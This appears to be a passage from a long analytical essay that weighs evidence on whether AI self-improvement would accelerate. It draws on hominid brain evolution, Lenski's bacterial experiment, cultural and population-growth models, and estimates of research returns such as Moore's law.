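Most brain growth therefore happened in about 1.2 million of the 3.2 million years. However, this result depends on the length of the periods. With 50,000-year periods, he could not distinguish the growth phases from random drift, and with 200,000-year periods, the quiet phases looked random instead. He chose 100,000 years because the fossil dates are uncertain by about that much. In the records of climate, animal life and hominid behaviour, he found no simple explanation for the turning points.

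Other researchers have found acceleration. Miller and colleagues compared the brain sizes of nine hominid species with those expected of primates of the same body weight. For *Homo sapiens*, the expected volume is 438 ml, less than a third of the actual volume. The excess grew over time, and a model of accelerating growth fitted the data clearly better than a model of steady growth. However, nine species averages are not many points for inferring a curve.

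Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, used 285 skulls. They repeated their analysis on a thousand versions of the data, each with different plausible dates, body weights, species labels and family trees. They found that brains grew within species, and faster in later species such as *Homo heidelbergensis*, *Homo sapiens* and above all the Neanderthals. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* disputes that processes within species produced the growth. It traces a fourfold rise over seven million years, from about 350 ml to a peak of 1,499 ml, but finds long periods without change.

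### Whether selection was constant

The argument also depends on the assumption that selection for larger brains did not grow stronger. By Yudkowsky's dates, brains gained 160 ml per million years before *Homo erectus* and 283 ml per million years afterwards. If selection was 1.8 times as strong in the later period, each unit of selection produced about the same gain in both periods. If it was ten times as strong, each unit produced less than a fifth of the earlier gain.

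Yudkowsky thinks that selection on brains almost certainly increased, because the more hominids did with their brains, the more their success depended on them. He therefore thinks the apparent acceleration is compatible with linear returns to selection. He adds that if the pressure rose enormously, human brains must have received far more optimisation than the short time suggests, and the gap between humans and chimpanzees may be correspondingly large. On this account, returns are linear only if the gap in ability is as large as the rise in pressure, and no one has measured either.

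Püschel and colleagues argue that their results are evidence against a single, constant, long-term pressure. They suggest that the acceleration fits a feedback process in which larger brains supported richer social life, culture, technology or language, which in turn favoured larger brains. If so, the hominid curve already includes some of the effect of feedback, and adding feedback to it would count that effect twice. For example, suppose that progress under constant effort would grow as the square root of time, but feedback made it linear. Someone who attributed the straight line to constant effort would predict exponential progress for a self-improving mind, when the correct prediction would be another straight line.

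Years may also be a poor measure of effort because most of the changes in brain size from one generation to the next cancelled out. Over the whole record, the net change averaged about 0.00011 standard deviations per generation. But Gingerich infers a typical change of 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, which is over a thousand times as fast and close to what biologists measure in living animals. If these changes had all gone in the same direction, brains would have completed three million years of growth in fewer than a hundred generations.

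No population could have sustained that rate, because it would have run out of useful genetic variation, and the one-generation rate is an extrapolation. Still, the difference suggests that larger brains gave no net advantage for most of the time, and that selection could have enlarged them much faster if they had. The million-year intervals may therefore be better evidence of when intelligence was advantageous than of how difficult it was to improve. Yudkowsky could answer that the brain was easier to enlarge than to reorganise, and that selection was reorganising it during those years. This may be right, but skulls preserve little evidence of such reorganisation.

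### Brain size, ability and culture

Yudkowsky believes most of the improvement was in how brains work, not in their size. He argues that organs can change size quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, humans would have evolved much sooner. Among living people, brain size has a correlation of about 0.3 with IQ scores, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation in scores. Childhood nutrition or illness may explain part of that correlation.

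Miller and colleagues note that, across primate species, absolute brain volume predicts performance on cognitive tests better than measures corrected for body weight. Volume is therefore a reasonable rough guide to cognitive ability over millions of years, but a poor one for the most recent period, when brains shrank slightly while human achievements multiplied. Two small-brained species, *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*, survived until well after other hominids had large brains, so larger brains were not the only way to succeed.

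Human achievements are also a poor measure of how much the brain improved, because chimpanzees don't accumulate knowledge as people do and live in much smaller numbers. Part of the difference between landing on the moon and fishing for termites with a stick may therefore come from crossing a threshold in communication. A skill that each learner copies correctly 90% of the time lasts for ten copies on average. At 95% it lasts for twenty, so a small improvement in the brain can double how long knowledge survives.

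Yudkowsky takes seriously the objection that the gain from language could happen only once. He imagines a civilisation in which passing on 1% of what each person learns, instead of nothing, brings most of the benefit, and going from 1% to 99% adds comparatively little. AI systems that shared their thoughts perfectly would then gain much less than humans did by learning to talk. But he points out that printing seems to have brought large gains long after speech and writing. He also thinks people may be only just over the threshold for sharing knowledge, since they can't copy complete skills from one head to another. The objection matters for the hominid argument because a one-time gain is weak evidence about the gains available afterwards.

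### Lucky planets and different designers

Evolution may also look easier than it is because observers exist only on planets where it produced intelligence. To show how this distorts the timing, Yudkowsky describes a crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks. Some of the locks take ten hours on average and others take a hundred, but a few lockpickers get through all five by luck. On average, those few spend about as long on the hundred-hour locks as on the ten-hour ones, so you can't tell from their times which locks were harder.

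He applies this to the history of life, drawing on work by Robin Hanson, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. If evolution required several very improbable steps, they should be spread fairly evenly over billions of years. Complex cells and multicellular life, which each took roughly a billion years, are plausible examples. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens* are too short to be likely to include such a step, and the fifty million years between mouse-like ancestors and humans are probably too short as well.

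This answer addresses the possibility of a single, extremely improbable step late in the process, but it is weaker against a milder selection bias. Several ape lineages lived through the same few million years, and people study the hominid record because that lineage produced people. A typical lineage that started with a similar brain might have made much less progress.

Engineers might find brains hard to improve even if natural selection improved them easily. Yudkowsky expects design to be easier than evolution at every stage, because engineers can plan ahead. For example, freely rotating wheels have evolved only a handful of times, since half a wheel is no use to an animal. He would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to match *Homo erectus* and then ninety more to match *Homo sapiens*, given how little evolutionary time the second step took. He concedes this is possible, because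 the difficulty curve for engineering could lie below the one for evolution at every point and still have a different shape.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

Laboratory evolution avoids several of these problems, because the experimenter controls the environment and can measure improvement directly. The longest such experiment began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. According to *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh medium every day. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later.

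*The stagnation paradox* reports that the populations had reached 73,500 generations when the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the work, and *Simulating the host niche* reports over 80,000. At 25 years per generation, 80,000 human generations would take two million years, longer than the interval between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*.

Researchers measure progress by mixing evolved bacteria with the revived ancestor and counting both after a day. *Relative fitness* is the ratio of their growth rates in this contest. A fitness of 1.5 means that the evolved bacteria double three times while the ancestor doubles twice. *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli* (Wiser and Lenski, 2015) points out that the measurements get less precise as the fitness gap widens, because few of the weaker competitors are left to count. The contest also measures only success against the ancestor.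 *The stagnation paradox* reports that the evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when grown alone.

Twenty years earlier, a biologist might have expected the bacteria to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand generations, *Microbial Experimental Evolution* notes, yet they were still improving after 61,500. Their progress has slowed greatly all the same. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, found that a power law describes fitness W better than a curve with a ceiling:

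W = (1 + bt)^a

Here t is the number of generations, and a and b are constants. Because a is far below 1, the curve keeps getting flatter but never stops rising. With the round values a = 0.1 and b = 0.005, fitness rises from 1 to 1.48 in the first 10,000 generations and only to 1.74 by generation 50,000, which is close to what actually happened.

Mutations, however, accumulated at a nearly constant rate for 20,000 generations, as Jeffrey Barrick and colleagues found in 2009 when they sequenced bacteria from one of the populations. Most of these mutations were probably beneficial, but each added less fitness than the one before. This is the fishing-out effect under unusually clean conditions. Evolution can therefore continue for a very long time while the returns on each mutation fall, at least in populations of many millions, so Yudkowsky's floor under the returns is lower than his argument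 suggests.

### Folding in the bacterial curve

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that fitter bacteria could speed up their own evolution in proportion to their fitness. Folding in the curve gives

W = (1 + (1 − a)bt)^(a/(1 − a))

With a = 0.1, the power rises from 0.1 to 0.111. The next table uses b = 0.005 again and gives time in generations of the original experiment.

| Time | Fitness under outside selection | Fitness with folding in |
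|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.27 | 1.29 |
| 10,000 | 1.48 | 1.53 |
| 50,000 | 1.74 | 1.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.34 | 2.55 |

The feedback loop makes hardly any difference, because the returns ratio is only 0.1 and the feedback exponent is −8. If fitness had continued in a straight line at its initial rate, it would have reached 26 after 50,000 generations under outside selection. With the feedback loop, the same line would give 72 billion. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on whether the curve for minds is more like the straight line or the bacterial curve. This is not a forecast for bacteria or AI, since fitter bacteria don't direct their own evolution and fitness in a flask is not intelligence.

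The bacteria did change how they evolved in one respect. Some populations acquired defects in copying or repairing DNA that made them mutate much more often. The population that Barrick's group studied was one of them, and it later accumulated hundreds more mutations, most of them apparently neutral. Lenski and colleagues found that differences in mutation rate explained some of the variation in fitness between populations, but that variation was small, so the populations with far more mutations gained only slightly more fitness.

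One reason is that these bacteria reproduce asexually. If two helpful mutations arise in different cells, their descendants compete, and one mutation usually dies out and has to arise again in the surviving line. Extra mutations increase this waste, much as extra researchers duplicate one another's work. In sexual species, recombination can bring both mutations together in one descendant.

Sex was therefore one of the rare changes to the way evolution searches. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (Read the Sequences), a later version of his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky says that each such change began a new epoch in which everything went faster. He adds that a good programmer would think of recombining genes at random within ten minutes. Hominids had sexual recombination from the start and the bacteria never acquired it, so the two records come from optimisers that search differently.

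### A fixed problem and a moving one

The environments differ even more. Lenski's bacteria live on a small daily ration of glucose, in conditions that were new to them in 1988 and have hardly changed since. A population in a new and simple environment can make large, easy improvements first, which leaves smaller ones for later. We would therefore expect diminishing returns in the bacteria, however hominids evolved.

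The problems hominids faced kept changing as they got better at solving them. Their rivals included other hominids, whose brains were growing too, and tools, fire and language created new uses for intelligence. So one improvement in intelligence could make the next more valuable.

The flasks are not completely static either. One population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the medium all along, gaining a second source of food. Another split into two types of bacteria, one forming large colonies and the other small ones. *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* reports that they coexisted for thousands of generations while both kept evolving, although biologists had not expected such a simple environment to support more than one type. Each type was now part of the other's environment, so a contest with the original ancestor no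 longer measured everything that selection was improving.

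## Evidence from the long history of culture, science and population

Culture has changed enormously over the past ten thousand years, while the human brain has changed little. The history of culture therefore shows what happens when the products of intelligence accumulate but the brain stays nearly the same. In *Social change with respect to culture and original nature*, the sociologist William Ogburn (1923) compared this growth to compound interest. He argued that a society with more inventions makes new ones faster, although the growth comes in jumps separated by quieter periods.

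### Creativity and loss

In *Why does human culture increase exponentially?* (2008), Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues start from historical counts of poems, musical works and scientific discoveries, which can rise exponentially. They ask whether such growth requires people to become more creative, or whether passing on what earlier generations made is enough.

A simple version of the argument needs two quantities. Suppose a population of constant size creates γ new cultural elements a year (songs, tools, proofs) and loses a fraction ℓ of those it has. If C is the number of elements, then

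dC/dt = γ − ℓC

Culture grows until losses match inventions, and levels off at γ/ℓ. Better teaching lowers ℓ and raises the ceiling. Even perfect teaching, with ℓ = 0, only turns the curve into a straight line. Transmission alone can't produce an exponential, which is the first of the two main conclusions that Enquist and colleagues reach. The other is that creativity has to rise with the amount of culture. If each existing element adds δ to the yearly number of inventions, the equation becomes

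dC/dt = γ + (δ − ℓ)C

Growth is now exponential in the long run if δ is larger than ℓ. In the following table, a population starts with no culture and invents ten elements a year unaided.

| Yearly loss | Added creativity per element | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 632 | 865 | 993 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 787 | 1,264 | 1,836 |
| none | none | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
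| 1% | 1% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 3% | 3,195 | 26,799 | 11 million |

The two middle rows are identical, although only one of the populations has a feedback loop. In the second row, the loop is too weak to overcome forgetting, so it only doubles the ceiling.

Counts of surviving works are weaker evidence for this loop than they look, because older works have had more time to disappear. Suppose composers had always written ten pieces a year, and 1% of the surviving pieces were lost each year. A historian would find about ten pieces from last year, 3.7 from a year a century ago and 1.4 from a year two centuries ago. The number of surviving pieces would rise by about 1% with each year of composition, even though composers had become no more creative. Population growth can also raise the total by adding poets and scientists, even if each is only as creative as before. Counts of tool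 types from archaeological sites fit an exponential only broadly, and *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation* points to periods of stagnation, sudden bursts and decline.

### What each generation has to learn

Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, objects that such models leave out the burden of knowledge on each new generation. He builds on a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in which every member of a new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the last one. Most do worse, but a few happen to do better. With N learners, average skill rises in each generation by

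s(ln N + 0.577) − c

where s measures how much the attempts vary and c is the typical loss in copying. The logarithm appears because the best of many attempts improves only slowly as the number of attempts grows. If the population is constant, skill rises by the same amount every generation, which is constant-rate progress.

Mesoudi then makes the difficulty of copying grow in proportion to the skill already reached. Progress now stops at a ceiling of s(ln N + 0.577)/c. With s = 1 and c = 0.1, the ceiling is 75 for a thousand people and 144 for a million, so multiplying the population by a thousand less than doubles the ceiling.

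His evidence that existing knowledge takes longer to learn as it accumulates comes partly from mathematics teaching. British pupils learn the subject in roughly the order in which people discovered it, and even master's students learn nothing discovered after about 1900. He also cites Benjamin Jones's analysis of 294 notable scientists and inventors, whose most productive age rose from about 32 in 1900 to 38 in 2000, mainly because they trained for longer. Losing six years of a working life matters, but it still leaves plenty of time for new work. Specialisation also makes the limit less severe, because people can contribute to science without learning all of it.

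### Papers, scientists and discoveries

Science has the best counts of any part of culture. According to Mesoudi, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price found that the number of papers in a field generally doubled every 10 to 15 years. But in a curve that Mesoudi reproduces, mathematics abstracts grew by 2.5% a year between 1868 and 1965, doubling every 28 years. For science as a whole, *How AI could slow scientific progress* gives a 500-fold rise in the rate of publication between 1900 and 2015, which is a doubling about every 13 years. Lutz Bornmann and colleagues, who combined several databases in 2021, put the long-run rate lower, at about 4% a year, or a doubling every 17 years.

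Price did not think this growth could last. He wrote that "all the apparently exponential laws of growth must ultimately be logistic", and pointed out that another hundredfold increase would leave the world with more scientists than people. At his doubling times, a hundredfold increase takes between 66 and 100 years. Half a century after his forecast, the number of papers was still climbing, which is consistent with his view because the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential.

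Price famously observed that most of the scientists who have ever lived are alive now. Steady exponential growth is enough to produce this pattern, so it isn't evidence that the growth rate has risen. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and a career lasts 45, seven-eighths of all the scientists there have ever been are still at work, and that fraction was the same in 1750 as in 1950.

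The number of scientists measures an input to research and the number of papers measures activity, so neither shows how much was discovered. *Science is getting harder* collects indicators meant to measure discovery itself, and finds no rise in discoveries to match the rise in scientists and publications. Michael Park and colleagues reported in 2023 that papers which make earlier work obsolete had become a smaller share of the total, while their absolute number stayed roughly constant. Staša Milojević used the variety of phrases in paper titles as a rough measure of the breadth of science, and found it growing much more slowly than the literature. These measures are also flawed, because a new phrase may name something trivial and citation habits have changed as the literature has grown. *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, a survey, argues that reporting metrics isn't enough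 without deciding what "progress" means.

### Chollet's straight line

The AI researcher François Chollet treats science as the nearest existing thing to a self-improving AI, and he thinks its record counts against an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity is not coming* he writes that progress in his own field and every other field he knows looks roughly linear. He explains this with a toy model in which the difficulty of each new discovery grows exponentially, so exponentially growing resources yield discoveries at a steady pace. In a 2017 essay he judged that physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, even though there were far more physicists in the later period.

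In an interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet says that recursive self-improvement is real, but that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. He treats the number of papers as a measure of the resources science consumes. He proposes measuring output by "temporal density of significance", meaning how many important discoveries are made in a given period.

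Scott Alexander similarly argued on his blog Slate Star Codex that constant progress from exponentially growing inputs "ought to be our null hypothesis". He was replying to writers who took falling output per researcher as a sign that something had gone wrong with science. An alchemist discovered phosphorus in the 1670s by experimenting with his own urine, while discovering element 117, which lasted milliseconds, took a custom-made isotope of calcium and a worldwide team. Alexander also imagined ten founders of psychology who made ten discoveries, each worth a page in an introductory textbook. The field now has a hundred thousand psychologists, and he thought it absurd to expect a hundred thousand such discoveries from each generation.

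The example is persuasive partly because it counts pages, and an introductory textbook can't have a hundred thousand of them, whatever psychologists discover. "Constant" also changes its meaning between his examples. New elements arrive at a constant number per decade, which is linear growth. But his debate began with computer chips, where constant progress meant exponential growth, with transistor density rising by 35% a year, as Acquisition Talk's *Is science slowing down?* (2018) notes in a dissent from his post. The OECD makes the related point that studies of research productivity assume a constant number of researchers would produce exponential gains if ideas were not getting harder to find, an assumption many people do not accept.

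The same progress can look linear or exponential depending on how it is measured. For example, someone throws darts blindly at a wall with a line painted on it and keeps track of the closest throw. After n throws, the best distance is on average about 1/n of the width of the wall. The number of records set is about ln n + 0.577, which is 7.5 after a thousand throws and 14.4 after a million. If the total number of throws doubles every year, precision grows exponentially, also doubling every year, while the number of records grows linearly, by about seven every ten years.

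Now suppose that a player who is twice as accurate can throw twice as often. Precision then grows exponentially through feedback alone, and records still arrive at a steady rate. A constant flow of important discoveries is therefore compatible with a working feedback loop, but harder to reconcile with hyperbolic growth, in which records would come faster and faster. Chollet's observation, if correct, is evidence against past acceleration in science but not against proportional-rate progress.

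Critics have attacked his unit in other ways. Florent Crivello argues in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* that civilisation as a whole has already "gone exponential". Judging progress by its significance also tends to make a curve look flatter, because people notice proportional changes more than absolute ones and benefit less from each further improvement. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky moves away from the word "recursive" and says he would now ask how the power of a cognitive system scales with more resources and further optimisation. The history of science is evidence on that question only for a system whose researchers can't be copied and take decades to train.

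### Population as effort

Over a longer period, population can stand in for the effort that goes into new technology. Population also depends on technology, since better farming feeds more people, so the two form a feedback loop. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modeled this loop and tested the model against estimates of world population going back a million years.

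Let N be population and A the level of technology. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the last. Using Kremer's rough estimate that land's share of output is one-third, total output is AN^(2/3) and income per person is A/N^(1/3). In the simplest version of the model, population grows until income falls back to a fixed subsistence level. Population is then proportional to A³, so a 10% improvement in technology eventually supports 33% more people at the same income per person.

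The other half of the model says that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore grows at a percentage rate gN, where g is research productivity per person. Because population grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms,

dN/dt = 3gN²

This is the growth equation with a feedback exponent of 2. Population follows a hyperbola, and its percentage growth rate is proportional to its size.

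Kremer divided the record into 37 periods, from a million years ago to the 1980s, and compared population at the start of each with the growth that followed. Annual growth was 0.52 percentage points higher for every additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero. Population statistically accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. When he estimated the power of N instead of fixing it at 1, he got values from 0.9 to 1.4, which correspond to feedback exponents between 1.9 and 2.4. He warned that these estimates are imprecise.

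Population would follow the same hyperbola even without feedback from population to technology, if technology drove its own growth with dA/dt proportional to A⁴. Kremer rejects this explanation because technology roughly doubled after the Second World War. Under that equation, the doubling should have raised technology's percentage growth rate eightfold, but the rate did not rise that much.

### How well the hyperbola fits

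Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a similar curve in 1960 without using any economics. They noticed that the population's growth rate rose with its size, and extrapolated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer assumes they were joking about the date. The table compares the population estimates Kremer used with a hyperbola that passes through the true figure for 1960 and reaches infinity on that day.

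| Year | Estimated population (millions) | Hyperbola (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 17 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 29 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 67 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 100 |
| 1000 | 265 | 197 |
| 1500 | 425 | 383 |
| 1800 | 900 | 890 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 1,590 |
| 1990 | 5,333 | 5,480 |

The hyperbola fits the population figures very closely from 1800 to 1990 and poorly before 1000 BC. The last row is misleading, because although population in 1990 was within 3% of the curve, it had grown by only 1.8% a year in the 1980s, when the hyperbola required 2.4%. A quantity can stay close to a hyperbola for a while after its growth has stopped accelerating. For the start of 2026, the hyperbola gives about 230 billion people, but the actual population was a little over eight billion.

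Kremer's regression has a similar weakness in the distant past. Starting from the four million people of 10,000 BC, his main estimate predicts only 5.3 million by AD 1500, instead of 425 million. For 5000 BC it implies growth of 0.003% a year, about a thirteenth of the recorded rate. These errors hardly affect the statistical fit, because early growth rates are all tiny and the much larger modern rates largely determine it.

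A weaker dependence on population fits the whole span better. Between 5000 BC and the 1960s, population rose about 600-fold and its growth rate about 60-fold, so the growth rate rose roughly as N^0.64. This happens to be close to the two-thirds power that Kremer's model gives if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. In that version, a constant population would make constant-rate progress. If population grows with technology, growth is still hyperbolic, because the number of inventors rises as the cube of technology.

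The growth rate also fell for long periods. By the same estimates, population grew by 0.12% a year in the last millennium BC but by only 0.04% a year in the next thousand years, even though the world had more people. Kremer attributes some later setbacks to the Mongol invasions, the Black Death and the wars of the seventeenth century. The loop seems to have been a tendency over thousands of years, and population size alone would have been a bad guide to growth in any particular century.

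### Continents without contact

World population gives only one history, in which many things rose together, so Kremer looked for regions with separate histories. Rising seas at the end of the ice age, around 10,000 BC, cut the land bridges between several inhabited regions, which then had no contact for most of the time until about 1500. If population drives technology, the larger regions should have advanced further.

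| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Density in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The technological ranking matched the ranking by area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The Tasmanians, who numbered a few thousand, had once made bone tools but lost the skill, an example of the loss term in the cultural equation. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, which covers 680 square kilometres, died out about four thousand years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that the technological ranking of four regions would match their ranking by area by chance only one time in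 24.

That is suggestive, but four regions is a small sample, and a larger landmass also has more wild plants and animals to domesticate and more kinds of climate. The model also predicts the regions' ranking better than it predicts the actual numbers. Its predicted density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual density, and matching the Old World requires a feedback more than six times as strong as the one Kremer measured in the world data.

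### Steps instead of a curve

Over the same history, growth may have sped up in steps. Hanson (2000) fitted total world output with a sequence of exponential growth modes (hunting, farming and industry), each growing at a steady rate. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. He inferred that another mode might begin within a century and double output in days instead of years, though he considered this inference weak.

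Over a long enough period, a series of growth modes like this resembles hyperbolic growth. If growth speeds up a hundredfold each time output rises 300-fold, the growth rate rises on average as the 0.8 power of output, which is close to Kremer's result. But under hyperbolic growth the growth rate keeps rising, whereas under growth modes it stays constant for a long time and then jumps suddenly, from a cause that doesn't appear in the earlier data. Three modes give only two transitions, which is little evidence for predicting the size of a third.

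David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) kept the hyperbola but added random shocks to the growth of world output, so that a run of good or bad luck affects later centuries instead of counting as separate errors. When the model is fitted to data from 10,000 BC onwards, its median path for world output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy might be less stable than it looks, not as a literal forecast.

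These fits use overlapping data, so none is independent of the others. Hanson used a series by DeLong (1998), who took his population figures from Kremer. For periods with no income data, DeLong estimated income from population growth, using a relation that held between about 1850 and 1950. The acceleration of ancient output in this series therefore partly reflects the acceleration in the population estimates.

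Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) mainly criticises the population estimates. He argues that the figures for early periods are little better than guesses, and that they can't distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a few exponential phases with transitions between them. In his view, the clear acceleration is the one around the Industrial Revolution. Kremer had anticipated part of this criticism. He argued that random errors would work against his result, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth after it look too fast, which links high growth to small populations. He worried more that historians' own theories had shaped their estimates, but thought this would probably work against his result too. His main source seemed to assume that population rises after a major invention and then levels off, and any gaps filled in with exponential curves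 would hide acceleration. That defence doesn't cover the three figures for dates before 10,000 BC, which come from another author.

Some of the acceleration remains even if the early population estimates are quite wrong. If the true population in 10,000 BC was two million instead of four million, average growth over the next ten thousand years rises from 0.037% to 0.044% a year. If it was eight million, growth falls to 0.031%. Both rates are far above the rate of less than 0.001% that Kremer gives for the preceding 190,000 years, and below the 0.07% between the year 1 and 1600. The long speed-up is therefore fairly secure, but it is still uncertain whether its shape is a hyperbola or a staircase.

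### Where the loop broke

Until recently, extra output mostly led to larger populations. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before 1500 and found that those with better technology and land had denser populations, but not clearly higher standards of living. Kremer's loop depends on this link between output and population, which no longer holds.

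His fuller model shows how the feedback could end itself. As population grows, technology advances faster, but population can grow only so fast, so eventually births can't keep up and income per person starts to rise. At low incomes, a rise means more surviving children. Above a certain level, families have fewer children because time becomes more valuable, education costs more and women have better-paid work. Population growth then slows while technology is still advancing.

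World population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, the highest rate in Kremer's table, and by 1.8% in the 1980s. The growth rate has since fallen below 1%, whereas his regression would give more than 4% for a population of eight billion. Wars and epidemics had pushed growth below the trend before, but those shocks were temporary. This time the cause was rising income, so there is no reason to expect a rebound.

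The rest of the loop still works, since more people produce more ideas that anyone can use. Kremer estimated both strengths in Jones's research equation by combining the historical pattern with modern growth of 2% a year in technology and 1% in population. His estimates correspond to λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, which give a returns ratio of 2. With these values, a loop in which the number of researchers rose in proportion to technology would accelerate. If the number of people is constant, technology grows as t^(5/3), so it gains more each year but its percentage growth keeps falling. The estimate depends heavily on two round numbers from a single period. A λ above 1 also means that researchers help one another more than they duplicate one another's work, and Jones's later models do not assume this.

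Research effort depended on more than population. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (1999) simulated a related model and credited a rise in the share of output going to inventors with much of the shift to modern growth. Even without population growth, a society can increase research by educating more people and paying more of them to do it, until there is nobody left to recruit.

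More technology need not lead to more people, or to more technology later. Ghirlanda, Enquist and Perc (2010), in *Sustainability of culture-driven population dynamics*, note that most causal models assume a positive feedback between culture and population. When they allowed culture to be lost and some of it to reduce population growth, the models could also produce collapse. Falling birth rates are a milder case of the same kind of feedback. The feedback between population and technology had sped up for thousands of years. It stopped accelerating within a few decades, while food and ideas were still available, because people used their higher incomes for something other than more children.

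## Evidence from research effort compared with research output

Population is a crude measure of research effort. For a single technology, economists can instead measure effort by research spending or the number of researchers, and compare the growth of effort with the growth of some measure of results. If effort doubles three times while results double six times, the returns ratio r is 2. This is useful for AI because people can estimate r from human research before any closed loop exists.

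The simplest method divides the growth rate of results by the growth rate of effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this the naive method in *Estimating Idea Production*. It gives the right answer only if results and effort have both been growing exponentially for long enough for their growth rates to settle. Suppose the true r is 2 (λ = 1 and β = 0.5), the number of researchers grows by 10% a year and technology by 20%, with continuous compounding. The number of researchers then starts growing by 50% a year. Technology's growth rate will eventually reach 100%, but it climbs slowly, so the ratio is about 0.5 over the first year and 0.94 over the first five. Anyone who relied on those five years would conclude that a closed loop would slow down, when it would accelerate.

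### Chips, crops, medicines and firms

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity. They calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, which allows for rising pay. Research productivity is the percentage growth per effective researcher.

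Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law. Keeping chip density doubling on schedule takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher now contributes less than 6% as much to the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues also found that research effort rose substantially and research productivity fell sharply in the other industries, products and firms they studied, including crops and medicines.

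Research productivity can fall even when the returns ratio r is far above 1, as happened with chip density, the most famous case of ideas getting harder to find. If chip density doubled every two years for forty years, it doubled twenty times. An eighteenfold rise in research effort is only 4.2 doublings, which makes r about 4.8. Eth and Davidson cite similar figures from Davidson's earlier work, about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, although both may be somewhat too high.

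Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy as a whole imply a very different r of about 0.32, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which also reports a replication that gave 0.25. Doubling the economy's productivity takes almost nine times as much research effort if r is 0.32, and sixteen times as much if it is 0.25. Whether AI research resembles chipmaking or the economy in general can therefore reverse the conclusion of an argument about AI.

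### Disputes about the measures

Bloom and colleagues mainly chose cases where they could match data on research output with data on research effort. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because it depended on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which came from different kinds of research. Their cases may therefore not be typical of technologies that draw on many fields.

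Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a brief comment on the paper, asks why constant effort should produce constant percentage gains. The objection applies more to the paper's title than to estimates of r, which compare doublings of research output with doublings of research effort.

But r does depend on how results are measured. Replacing a measure of technology with its square turns every doubling into two, which doubles r. The threshold of 1 is meaningful only on a scale where doubling the technology doubles the research workforce, as it roughly does for the efficiency of AI software. Doubling economy-wide productivity has no such direct effect on the number of researchers.

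Productivity is also hard to measure, because economists calculate it as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. Erdil and colleagues point out that this remainder changes with assumptions about education, wages and national income. In 2022, for example, Jones separated the gains due to better technology from those due to better use of people and resources. This separation leaves less growth to attribute to ideas, which lowers the estimate of r.

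Effort is also hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues cite an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that correcting for wages may not be enough, because a growing field's new recruits may be less productive than its existing researchers. Suppose a field triples its staff, the newcomers are half as productive as the original researchers, and results quadruple. Effective effort has only doubled, so r is 2, but measuring effort by head count would give 1.26. Better equipment causes the opposite error. If the researchers also got much faster computers, effort grew by more than the head count did, and r is lower than the estimate based on head count.

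*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) questions whether the underlying model holds for very fast growth, since economists have tested such models on growth of a few percent a year, far below what an intelligence explosion could produce. Jones's equation puts no limit on how many people can work at once, so if λ is 0.6, a million times as many researchers would immediately make progress almost 4,000 times as fast. AI software that used to double in efficiency every eight months would then double every hour and a half, even if the experiments needed to improve it took weeks.

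### Estimates for software

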